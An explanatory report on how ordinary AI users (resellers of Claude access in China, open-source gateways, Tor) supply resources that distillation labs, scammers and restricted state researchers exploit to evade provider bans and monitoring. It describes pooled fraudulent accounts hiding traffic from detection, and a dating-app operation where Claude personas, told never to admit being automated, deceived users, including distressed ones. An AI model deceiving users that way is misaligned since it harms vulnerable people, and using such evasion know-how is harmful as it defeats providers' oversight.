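# How ordinary AI use builds resources that capable misusers exploit

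## What ordinary users supply, and where the idea comes from

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) mean no harm by it. They ask questions, write code, download models to run at home and publish small tools that other people use. This activity creates shared resources: markets, stores of data, free software and heavy traffic. Ordinary users are people and firms who intend no harm by their own use of AI, including hobbyists and those whose only violation is of a provider's terms of service. Capable misusers can draw on the same resources. They are people, criminal groups, companies or state bodies with the skill and intent to turn those resources to serious misuse. The enabling effect is the misuse that becomes possible, cheaper or harder to detect because many ordinary users are active.

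The US company Anthropic, for example, does not sell its Claude models in China, but students, professors, programmers and hobbyists there buy access from unauthorised resellers for as little as a tenth of the official price, as Qian (2026) reports in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Rival AI laboratories also bought from resellers. They wanted Claude's answers for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A student who bought homework help from that network would unknowingly have helped to hide the laboratories' traffic.

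### Four things a crowd can supply

Liquidity means having enough buyers and sellers that anyone can get access, accounts or tools quickly and cheaply. It arises when steady demand makes specialising profitable. In the Claude trade, Qian found merchants who register accounts in bulk, services that rent out foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and operators who forward the requests. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so if Anthropic bans one operator, the suppliers and customers are still there for the next.

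Ordinary use produces data as a by-product. Resellers can keep every question and answer that passes through their servers. Records of programming work are especially valuable for training because they contain long chains of reasoning and fixes that a human has checked. Chinese developers say that some resellers sell these logs, but Qian could not verify that anyone does so systematically, so data is still only a possible resource in this market.

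People create tooling when they write software for their own needs and publish it. Most of the resellers' systems, for example, run on one-api or its offshoot new-api, open-source programs that spread requests over a pool of credentials. Willison (2026), a software developer summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, calls both legitimate products.

Cover is ordinary activity that makes a misuser's activity hard to pick out. It arises from volume alone, without anyone having to build or sell anything. It is also the easiest of the four to lose. Anthropic caught the distillation campaigns partly because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on the same prompt tens of thousands of times, which no ordinary customer does.

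These resources differ in how long they last. A published program or a copied dataset still works after everyone else has stopped using it, but liquidity and cover last only while ordinary users remain active. A measure that drives those users away would therefore weaken a reseller's cover fairly soon, but the software would still work.

### Released is not the same as usable

The way a developer releases a model affects what a misuser can take from its ordinary users. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to the developer's computers, usually through an API, which lets one program call another. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides access more finely, into six levels: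 fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a component is available from whether people can use it, which they call access. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs) and utility (which languages, media and lengths of text the system handles). Their cost estimates from early 2025 show how much access can differ among models with published weights. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally at reduced numerical precision took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. Full precision raised the figure to $300,000. By contrast, a hobbyist could run a small open-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on a personal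 computer.

People other than the original developer do much of the work of closing that gap. They compress models, write interfaces, and maintain the libraries and guides that let a newcomer get a model running in an evening. Solaiman and colleagues list the benefits for students, start-ups and researchers with little money, but warn, "Malicious actors have equal access to open tools." They also argue that as more people gain access, both the number who benefit and the number of potential misusers go up. The enabling effect adds a feedback loop, in which more users produce more tools, and those tools make the model easier for the next person to use, whether or not that person means harm.

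Providers also have more control over closed models. A provider can watch the requests that come through its API, limit their rate and cut off a customer, but it can do none of this once someone runs the weights on a private machine. So cover matters mainly for closed models, because a person with a local copy has no provider to hide from. For open weights, the crowd mainly contributes tooling.

Agents complicate both cases. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take many steps, such as running commands or browsing websites, with little supervision. This software is often public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names PentAGI, a publicly downloadable framework for automating attacks on computer systems, and says such frameworks reproduce much of the tooling that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025. If the framework is open but the model that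 drives it is closed, a misuser needs both the framework and access to the model's API.

### Anonymity as a collective product

The idea that harmless users can protect other users, including strangers, predates widespread AI use. Dingledine and Mathewson worked it out in *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006) for Tor, the anonymity network they helped develop. Tor sends a user's traffic through a series of independently run servers. Each server removes one layer of encryption, and none has access to the whole route from the user to the destination.

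They argue that two people can keep a message secret on their own if both use the encryption software correctly, but need other people's traffic around them to conceal that they are talking at all. An observer who sees only two people on a network knows who is talking to whom. The people who might be responsible for an action, as far as the observer can tell, form what Dingledine and Mathewson call the anonymity set. Each newcomer enlarges it, even one who never contacts the existing users. An organisation therefore cannot build such a network for its sole use. If an intelligence agency ran a private one, every connection leaving it would point back to the agency, so the agency has to let the public use it too.

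However, the number of people in the set overstates their protection when an observer suspects some more than others. If the observer suspects Alice, Bob and Carol equally, Alice is one of three. If the observer puts 98% of the suspicion on Alice and 1% on each of the others, she has almost no anonymity, even though the set still has three members. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, captures the difference. The effective size of the set is 2^H, where H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* and *p* is the share of suspicion on each person. Equal suspicion gives an effective size of 3, while the 98% case gives about 1.1. Users who behave differently from everyone else, by keeping odd hours or using unusual software, also make suspicion uneven and reduce the effective size. The repetitive prompts that exposed the distillation campaigns are a modern example.

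Two further points in the paper apply to AI. The first is that a new network is unsafe while it is small, which keeps it small. Dingledine and Mathewson expected people with modest security needs to break this deadlock, so a privacy system has to attract hobbyists before it can protect anyone in real danger. The second is what they call reputability, the public's view of a network's social value based on who uses it. "The more cancer survivors on Tor, the better for the human rights activists," they wrote, because respectable users make the network harder to shut down and less attractive to powerful investigators. The cancer survivors help a drug dealer in the same way, since the effect doesn't depend on whether the people who benefit have a good cause.

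Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, tried to estimate the size of the harmful minority on Tor. They used data for most of 2019 from Tor's entry nodes, the first servers that a user's traffic reaches. They compared users who connected to hidden services (sites that exist only inside Tor) with those who used Tor to reach the ordinary web, treating the first group as a proxy for probable harm and the second for probable benefit. On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of users connected to hidden services. The share was about 7.8% in countries that the organisation Freedom House rates as free, 6.7% in partly free ones and 4.8% in those rated not free. This makes sense, since people under censorship have more reason to use Tor for ordinary news.

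That is roughly fourteen people on the ordinary web for each visitor to a hidden service, though the categories are rough. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner concedes that some hidden services do no harm and that plenty of ordinary web use is not beneficial, but he holds that most hidden-service traffic goes to content that is bad for society. Other research partly supports him. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024) cites a 2013 survey that found child sexual abuse material on 206 of 1,171 hidden services, or 17.6%, and separate measurements in which those sites drew the most visits. So a minority of sites may account for much of the traffic.

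The 6.7% is also an average over countries and days, not the share of all Tor users. Small countries with few users, such as Liechtenstein and New Zealand, had unusually high percentages, and a day in Liechtenstein counts as much as a day in the United States. A larger problem here is that the study describes who was on the network but does not test whether the harmful users needed the others. The harmful users' cover may also be limited. If researchers can tell the two groups apart at the entry nodes, at least statistically, so can another observer in the same position.

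### Dynamite, drones and small violent groups

Ordinary users sustain anonymity networks, which hide people. In her book *Power to the People* (2019), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin asked what happens when they sustain something that is a weapon, or can become one. Her summary of the book in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. Nuclear weapons and radar came from a closed revolution, in which states could restrict access because the work was expensive, difficult and secret. In an open revolution, new technology spreads through commerce to professionals, serious amateurs, hobbyists and ordinary consumers. Small groups can then do things that once took a national army: mobilise people for violence, strike at a distance, and combine complex systems.

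Dynamite is her main precedent, which Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021) covers in some detail. Alfred Nobel wanted an industrial explosive that was safer and stronger than the alternatives. Armies showed little interest because it was too unstable for artillery, but mines and railways bought it in quantity. Imitators followed, until there were as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict a product that so much industry relied on. Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and anarchists in many countries used it as a weapon.

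This comes close to the enabling effect. Peaceful customers paid for the factories and made the product common. They also gave governments a reason to leave it alone, which resembles the way Tor's respectable users make it reputable. Such political protection is not among the four resources, but it affects how any of them could be controlled. Cronin's other historical case, the Kalashnikov rifle, fits less well because states did most of the spreading. The Soviet Union kept the rifle secret at first and later supplied it to allies. Hobby drones are a better modern parallel, since Hezbollah, Hamas and the Islamic State all used consumer models or started their own programmes.

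Deborah Avant, a political scientist in the Law and colleagues roundtable, objected that the traits that make a technology useful to violent groups, such as low cost, ease of use and many possible uses, also make it useful to everybody else. Regulation aimed at those traits would affect both groups of users. Cronin replied by calling for a middle way between repression and laissez-faire, which leaves open where to draw the line. Avant also asked why Cronin's book covers dynamite and the Kalashnikov and not other weapons. Cronin answered that she chose them for their outsized effect on political violence, and that she had also looked at explosives that failed to catch on. That is a fair answer for a history of how weapons spread, but cases chosen for their impact cannot show how often an open technology ends up arming anyone.

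In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hacking operations and individuals. This makes the book's discussion out of date on one point, since Jennifer Spindel, another of the reviewers, took it to imply that non-state groups would stay below the technical level of states and large companies. Anthropic's cases included a political activist working with stolen API keys who kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and says they are not typical, so they are evidence of what a lone operator can now do but don't show how common such operations are.

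### Three questions for each case

Cronin's history and the Tor research both make the enabling effect plausible. Neither shows that it operates in a given AI market, and it is easy to see a crowd and a crime in the same place and assume that one fed the other. Three questions guard against that:

1. Did ordinary use create the resource?
2. Did a capable misuser demonstrably use it?
3. What would that misuser have done without it?

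Dynamite does well on the first two questions, since industrial demand built the supply and named groups used the product in attacks. The answer to the last is less clear because gunpowder and nitroglycerine already existed, so the bombers had alternatives, though weaker or more dangerous ones. Ordinary demand gave them the advantage dynamite had over the next best explosive. People debating the release of AI models use the same reasoning when they discuss marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing technology allows.

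The evidence is also uneven. Prices, download counts and published code can show who built a resource. Proof that a particular misuser relied on it usually comes from the provider or security company that investigated, and both have interests in the matter. Anthropic, for example, is a party to the distillation dispute it describes. There is seldom any direct record of what the misuser would have done without the resource. The closest evidence comes from cases where the resource disappeared, through a ban, a takedown or a price rise, and someone tracked whether the misuse fell or moved elsewhere.

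## The market for resold access to closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict the use of their models from China, and China's national firewall blocks much of the access they still allow. People there buy access anyway, often on Taobao, the country's largest shopping site. In *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, Qian went through the Taobao listings in spring 2025. Merchants had to disguise ChatGPT, at one point as a book, because it was the only American model the Chinese government had explicitly banned. They advertised Claude by name, and it outsold the other models they could offer openly. The leading seller had more than 50,000 transactions. Many reviewers were computing students, some of whom credited Claude with getting them through a course or into a PhD programme.

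In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about resellers of AI model access, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, in a notice Xinhua published as *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026). The ministry said resellers appeal to buyers because one account reaches many models, Chinese payment apps work, and buyers can get around network blocks and providers' restrictions, often for less than the official price. The saving matters most to light users. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs about 140 yuan a month, while a reseller may charge a few yuan for a million tokens, according to *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a report by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet on the profits of token reselling, published on Wallstreetcn.

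Companies also buy resold access. Some use it for internal work, and others build the resold model into their own products. The largest firms have other options. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. A firm that uses its own foreign subsidiary isn't buying from a reseller, so these cases should be excluded from estimates of the resale market's size. No good estimate exists. The closest substitute is an anecdote in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, in which an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building says that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models.

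### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai has bought credit from a reseller and asks her coding agent to fix a bug. The agent sends its requests to the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's. Each request contains her instruction, the relevant code and a list of the tools the model may use. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes what happens next. The reseller's server checks that she is a customer, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. Anthropic's servers accept the credential, run the model and charge the account. The answer comes back through the reseller, whose software counts the tokens and reduces her balance. If the answer contains a command, her agent may run it on her computer and send the result back by the same route.

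Encryption protects a request on its way to the reseller and again on its way from the reseller to the model provider. The reseller decrypts it in between, so its operator can read, store or change the request, or send it to a cheaper model. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that the customer usually cannot see what the reseller forwards. The reseller also controls the model name on the reply, so the customer cannot rely on it to tell which model answered. If the customer buys from a small merchant who buys wholesale from a larger one, the request passes through two such servers, and the customer may not be able to tell which of them caused a fault.

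Anthropic, by contrast, can see the pooled account and the reseller's server but not the programmer. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways, the programs that do this forwarding, with connections to OpenAI and Anthropic. None tied each customer to a separate provider credential by default. An operator who installs standard software and keeps the default settings therefore gives customers some cover, even without trying to hide them.

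The same pooling can leak information between customers. Providers temporarily cache long prompts to avoid processing the same opening text twice, and they report how many tokens came from the cache. Sun and colleagues had two test customers send the same long, random prompt through the same gateway, one after the other. When the two shared a credential, the second customer's reply showed a cache hit on all five gateways, which revealed that somebody had already sent that text. Even a careful operator would find it difficult to separate every customer. OpenAI divides its caches by organisation, and Anthropic's direct API divides them by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with one Anthropic organisation and more than 100 customers must put some of them in the same workspace.

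### Where the accounts come from

Qian divides the trade into suppliers, operators and customers. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, written for the anti-fraud company Vectoral, adds pool operators. They combine dozens or hundreds of accounts from merchants, replace the ones that providers ban and sell the combined capacity to transfer stations. The stations resell it through Chinese-language shops with billing and customer support. Many operators run both the pool and the shop.

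Other sellers operate between the station and the final customer. Some buy tokens wholesale and repackage them on Taobao. Others work as agents for commissions of 20% to 40%, according to Tech Planet. Many of the Taobao merchants Qian found in 2025 had topped up game accounts or sold foreign subscriptions at a discount before, so they already had customers and knew how to handle overseas payments.

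The accounts come from several sources. Some operators buy from authorised distributors, who get wholesale prices. Employees of large technology firms sometimes resell their employer's cheap or unlimited access. Other accounts come from free trials, shared subscriptions or corporate and educational discounts, and some are paid for with stolen cards. Qian could not establish how large this last share is. This matters for judging the trade as a whole, because paying with stolen cards is fraud, while sharing subscriptions is mainly a breach of contract.

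Free chat services are another source. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects, 93% of them created in 2026, that turn free access to a website or app into an API. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 expressly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Ten projects held 89% of the GitHub stars, and 90 shared some revision history because developers had copied from one another. A hobbyist could run one of these programs at home for a single user. Lenhard describes forum discussions in which resellers use similar methods to stock their pools, but Hou and colleagues measured code and not customers, so how much resellers use these projects is unknown.

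### How a dollar of tokens comes to cost one yuan

In May 2026 Qian found resellers typically charging 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 at the official rate. With about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of roughly 86%. Lenhard's figures are more extreme. Among the 49 resellers he tracks, the ten cheapest had median discounts of between 94% and 98%, and one package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 2 cents per dollar. (He misstates this rate as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent. It is 0.13 yuan for each dollar of usage.)

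Qian explains the price with a phrase from Chinese developers, "one fish, three meals", meaning that an operator can earn from the same customer three times. The first source of income is a markup on access that the operator got cheaply. Splitting subscriptions may be the most important way to get cheap access. A flat monthly plan allows far more use than the same money would buy through the API, so an operator can divide one plan among many people who each use a little.

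In an example from Tech Planet, an operator buys 100 Claude Max subscriptions at $200 a month each, puts 20 customers on each and charges every customer $50 a month. Monthly revenue is $100,000. Tech Planet puts the profit at 560,000 yuan, or about $80,000, but this subtracts only the subscription fees. Banned accounts, servers, support staff and agents' commissions would all reduce it. Customers save money only if each subscription provides more than $1,000 worth of use at API rates, because that is what its 20 customers pay in total. That is plausible for heavy coding plans, but it depends on Anthropic not noticing that 20 people share an account.

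Resellers also profit by giving customers less than they advertise. They can send a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one and relabel the answer, or overstate the number of tokens used. Some extra charges are accidental. Providers charge little for text already in their cache, but a reseller that keeps switching accounts loses the cached text and pays full price for it again, as does the customer. Qian says that an outsider can hardly tell this from deliberate overcharging.

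Resellers' third source of income is their customers' logs. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the markup only attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. She reasons that resellers need this extra income to charge as little as 5% or 10% of the official rate. Low prices don't establish this on their own, because an operator who pays nothing for accounts, or who delivers a cheap model under an expensive name, could also charge 5% and make money.

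Her evidence for the three is uneven. Anyone can check the advertised prices, and several independent accounts describe the same sources of cheap access. For substitution, she relies on customers' complaints and other researchers' tests. For the logs, she relies on developers' statements and some datasets of Claude's reasoning, published without a clear origin on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. She first calls the systematic sale of logs unverified, which fits this evidence better than her later statement in the same article that customers' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets".

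Two later accounts add a little evidence. The Ministry of State Security says that some stations sell customers' data to model developers for training, but it names no station and gives no example. Tech Planet interviewed a partner in a website that tests resellers. He said that many operators had received offers for their data, mostly from buyers who wanted it for distillation, and that most operators he had spoken to kept no logs because selling them is illegal. Operators have an obvious reason to deny keeping logs, so his account is better evidence of demand for the logs than of how many are sold.

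### What the customers received

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified academic papers that relied on resold access to language models. The team started with papers from two leading 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one reseller. They then searched GitHub for those resellers' addresses, which led them to more papers and more resellers, for a total of 187 papers and 17 resellers. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of the papers. Some researchers had therefore published results under the name of a model they could not be sure they had used.

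Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. Four services had closed by the time the paper was written. Eleven used open-source gateway software, mainly one-api and new-api.

The researchers then tested three of the services in depth, with eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends each endpoint a set of chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, matched the wrong model. On two services, for example, the model offered as GPT-5 resembled a small open-weight model from the Chinese GLM family. The tool was right 96% of the time in a controlled test, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

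A failed check does not always mean the customer got a worse model. In four of the eleven cases, the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same company, such as Gemini-2.5-flash in place of Gemini-2.0-flash. One of the resellers that made this swap still profited because it charged about seven times the official price for the older model. The other cases could reflect careless routing as easily as fraud.

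In the best-known result, Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions on a benchmark drawn from the US medical licensing exam through Google's own API, but averaged about 37% through the three resellers. The researchers measured this drop on only those three services, and the fingerprint matched the correct model on all of them, though Qian cites the drop as evidence of widespread model swapping across 17 services. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have used the real Gemini with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. If so, a customer could receive the advertised model and still get much worse answers.

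The audit is a limited guide to the Chinese market. Its sample came from academic code, the three services were chosen partly for their popularity, and the tests ran from September to December 2025 in a business where operators often change suppliers. The trade Qian describes centres on Claude models, which the tests did not include.

Wu and colleagues filled part of that gap in late 2026 by testing 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual questions that the official models usually get right and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten low-price services gave noticeably different answers from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the result only suggests a link. Zhang and colleagues had found no relationship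 between price and lost accuracy. In Wu's tests, one low-price service scored 70% on the Opus questions against 99% for the official model, and a second round 11 to 18 days later found a similar shortfall. Other services' results changed between rounds.

The method can also miss substitutions between similar models. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and their test detected the change only 4% of the time. Their sample is also biased, because they chose services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sent all requests from the United States. That leaves out much of the trade conducted through Chinese shops and payment apps.

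Their billing tests show why advertised discounts can mislead. For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. Wu and colleagues could compare bills with account balances at six services, and one of them charged for such a surplus. Suppose a reseller charges a seventh of the official price per token but adds 10,000 tokens to a request of 1,000. The customer then pays for 11,000 tokens, which comes to 57% more than the official input charge. The same addition would hardly matter on a very long request. The surplus may come from extra instructions that the service actually sends to the model, but the customer still pays for them.

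### Authorised aggregators

A business can forward requests to many models without being a reseller in the sense used here. OpenRouter, an American aggregator, gives developers one account and one bill for models from many companies. Sun and colleagues report its claim to handle more than 200 trillion tokens a month for 10 million users. Qian says such aggregators charge standard rates under open agreements with providers. Zhang and colleagues counted a service as a shadow API, their term for an unauthorised reseller, if it got around regional restrictions, sold access through its own credentials or credit, and did not disclose where it sent requests. They excluded OpenRouter because it publishes its routes.

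Authorised aggregators and transfer stations use much the same technology. Sun and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers could detect one another's cached prompts on 12 of the 28 models they tested, so authorised aggregators can also make many people look like one account to the provider. The two businesses differ in accountability. If a provider finds abuse in traffic from an authorised aggregator, it knows which company to contact and has an agreement to enforce. If the traffic comes from a transfer station, the provider can ban the account but may never learn who ran the station or who sent the request.

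### What ordinary demand pays for

Providers keep banning the accounts in resellers' pools, so operators keep buying replacements with customers' money, often paid in advance. Tech Planet reports that about 90% of people who buy a 199-yuan package never use all of it, so light users help cover the cost of heavier ones. The number of light users also attracts competitors. Profit margins for operators who buy through regular channels have fallen to about 30%, and some new reseller stations have closed within a week. The price war makes access cheaper for all customers, whatever they want it for. Legal risk has not stopped the competition, although Shanghai police detained one operator in May 2026 and released the person on bail 37 days later.

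The share of the money that comes from ordinary users is less certain. Neither Qian nor Lenhard has a breakdown of sales by type of customer. The evidence for large industrial buyers is poor. An anonymous poster on a forum that Lenhard studied described distillation as a trade worth billions of yuan, with large operators earning hundreds of thousands a day. If that were true, a few industrial buyers might pay for most of the pools, and students and hobbyists would matter more for the cover their traffic provides than for the money they spend. But the Taobao sales show that ordinary demand could support at least a retail trade by itself. Tech Planet also reports that B.AI, a transfer station launched by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun on 1 May 2026, claimed 1.7 million registered users within a week. Sun was spending heavily on subsidies, and people who registered may not have bought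 anything, but the figure suggests that many were at least curious.

Resale customers played a smaller part in the development of the software. One-api and new-api give an operator a control panel for adding providers and keys, setting prices, issuing customer accounts and keeping logs. The programs charge each customer for the tokens used, times a multiplier that the operator sets. Companies also use them to share their own accounts among staff and limit each team's spending, and this lawful demand would exist even if nobody resold access. Lenhard found one-api about four times as often as new-api among the resellers he tracks, although only new-api had built-in customer payments. Most of these resellers had taken one-api, the more general tool, and added a way to collect money.

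## Who else used the resellers: rival labs, scammers and state researchers

Transfer stations forward any request their customers pay for, not just requests for help with code. In reports from February and September 2026, Anthropic traced reseller traffic to rival AI laboratories, a company running deceptive dating apps, and scientists at state institutions. The laboratories sent by far the most traffic, because distillation requires a very large number of answers.

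### Why distillation takes so many requests

To distil a model, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), saves its answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to predict them token by token. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. For example, Google distils its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones, according to Toner (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner is a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

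The original 2015 technique trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible output. Commercial APIs don't expose enough information for that, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. An outsider has to work from finished text, which carries less information per example.

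Worked solutions can still teach a model a great deal. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that initially solved under 1% of a set of school maths problems. It solved 3.4% after training on questions with only final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked solutions from commercial models. The advantage of worked solutions was much smaller on a harder set, where the model solved between 12% and 16% with them and 11% with final answers alone.

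A leading laboratory needs examples of many kinds of task. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3, an open model, and he considers ten times that amount reasonable. He assumes that an exchange with Claude is 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, so 20 billion tokens would take 800,000 to 2 million exchanges. A Chinese laboratory that wants this many exchanges with Claude has to spread them over many accounts, and Anthropic would not knowingly sell it any.

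### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not say which company had used the network of more than 20,000 accounts that also served unrelated customers, or what share of that network's traffic was ordinary.

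Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. The periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The traffic may have grown after early June,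 or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba as it investigated.

The September report accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
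| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

The totals cover different lengths of time, so comparing them doesn't show how much DeepSeek's traffic had grown. In July it averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed in February to DeepSeek's whole campaign.

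Not every exchange produced a new training example, either. Zhipu used most of the exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help build its training infrastructure, which is closer to ordinary programming work. The totals measure how much the laboratories used Claude, but only roughly how much they learned from it.

Alibaba's accounts are the best evidence that competing labs used the same resellers, because some of those accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

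### Conversations as training material

Laboratories need good prompts as well as good answers. In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. Ordinary users produce such prompts all day by bringing real problems to a model, and the September report describes several ways laboratories obtained them.

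Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if they came from its Kimi model, according to Anthropic. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, sent requests containing internal code and working credentials from several Chinese firms. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. These people's requests passed through a reseller even though they had not gone to one.

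Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo model, saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude. Most of this traffic started near the end of a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect developers' conversations. The timing is consistent with that, but companies also run free trials to win customers.

SenseTime's training material included conversations with Claude bought from outside vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations. Anthropic says more generally that resellers save customers' exchanges and sell them to laboratories. The SenseTime case is firmer evidence of a trade in logs than Qian had when she called systematic sales unverified, because it identifies a buyer. But it doesn't identify a seller, price or quantity, and the transcripts may not have come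 from the kind of transfer station that advertises on Taobao.

According to the same report, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The reseller sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. The hidden ownership is better evidence for that inference than the choice of models. A purely commercial reseller might also sell only those models, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly.

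### The dating apps

Another of the resellers' customers was an app studio based in China, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001. It ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas, run by Claude, talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages.

The studio made money by limiting users' messages and matches and selling them more for in-app coins. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, hired to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls and follow users on social media. These workers earned a fee for each message, call and follow, and another company's model suggested replies for them to send. The studio told Claude never to admit that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls.

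Resellers gave the studio a changing supply of accounts and a way around Anthropic's ban on use from China. The resellers' other customers may have helped hide the studio's activity, but its instructions hid it better because they looked like those of an ordinary companion app, which is a lawful and common product. No single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some with users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

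### Scientists at state institutions

For the September report, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. The researchers were not allowed to use Claude, but most of their work was ordinary civilian science. Some of it could have served both peaceful and military ends. Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 efforts went through resellers.

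One account belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The application proposed work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, with the stated aim of understanding how a virus could be weakened. Anthropic considers such knowledge useful for defence and potentially for harm, but did not allege that the scientists in its case studies intended harm.

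In another case, the developers of an AI platform for life scientists used resellers to obtain Claude for their own programming. The platform served dozens of researchers, some with military affiliations, and reached Claude through a service that did not retain the content of requests. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and soon began using ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities.

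Most of these scientists are ordinary users by the definitions used here, since breaking Anthropic's regional rules does not make their research harmful. A few may have been doing something more serious. If so, their civilian colleagues' similar questions hid them better than programmers' requests would have, because a request about a virus stands out less among other biology requests.

### What the accused companies and governments say

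Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its February report presented distillation as another reason for US export controls on advanced chips. Outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its attributions. But Toner notes that OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese firms, and she says the evidence that it happens is strong.

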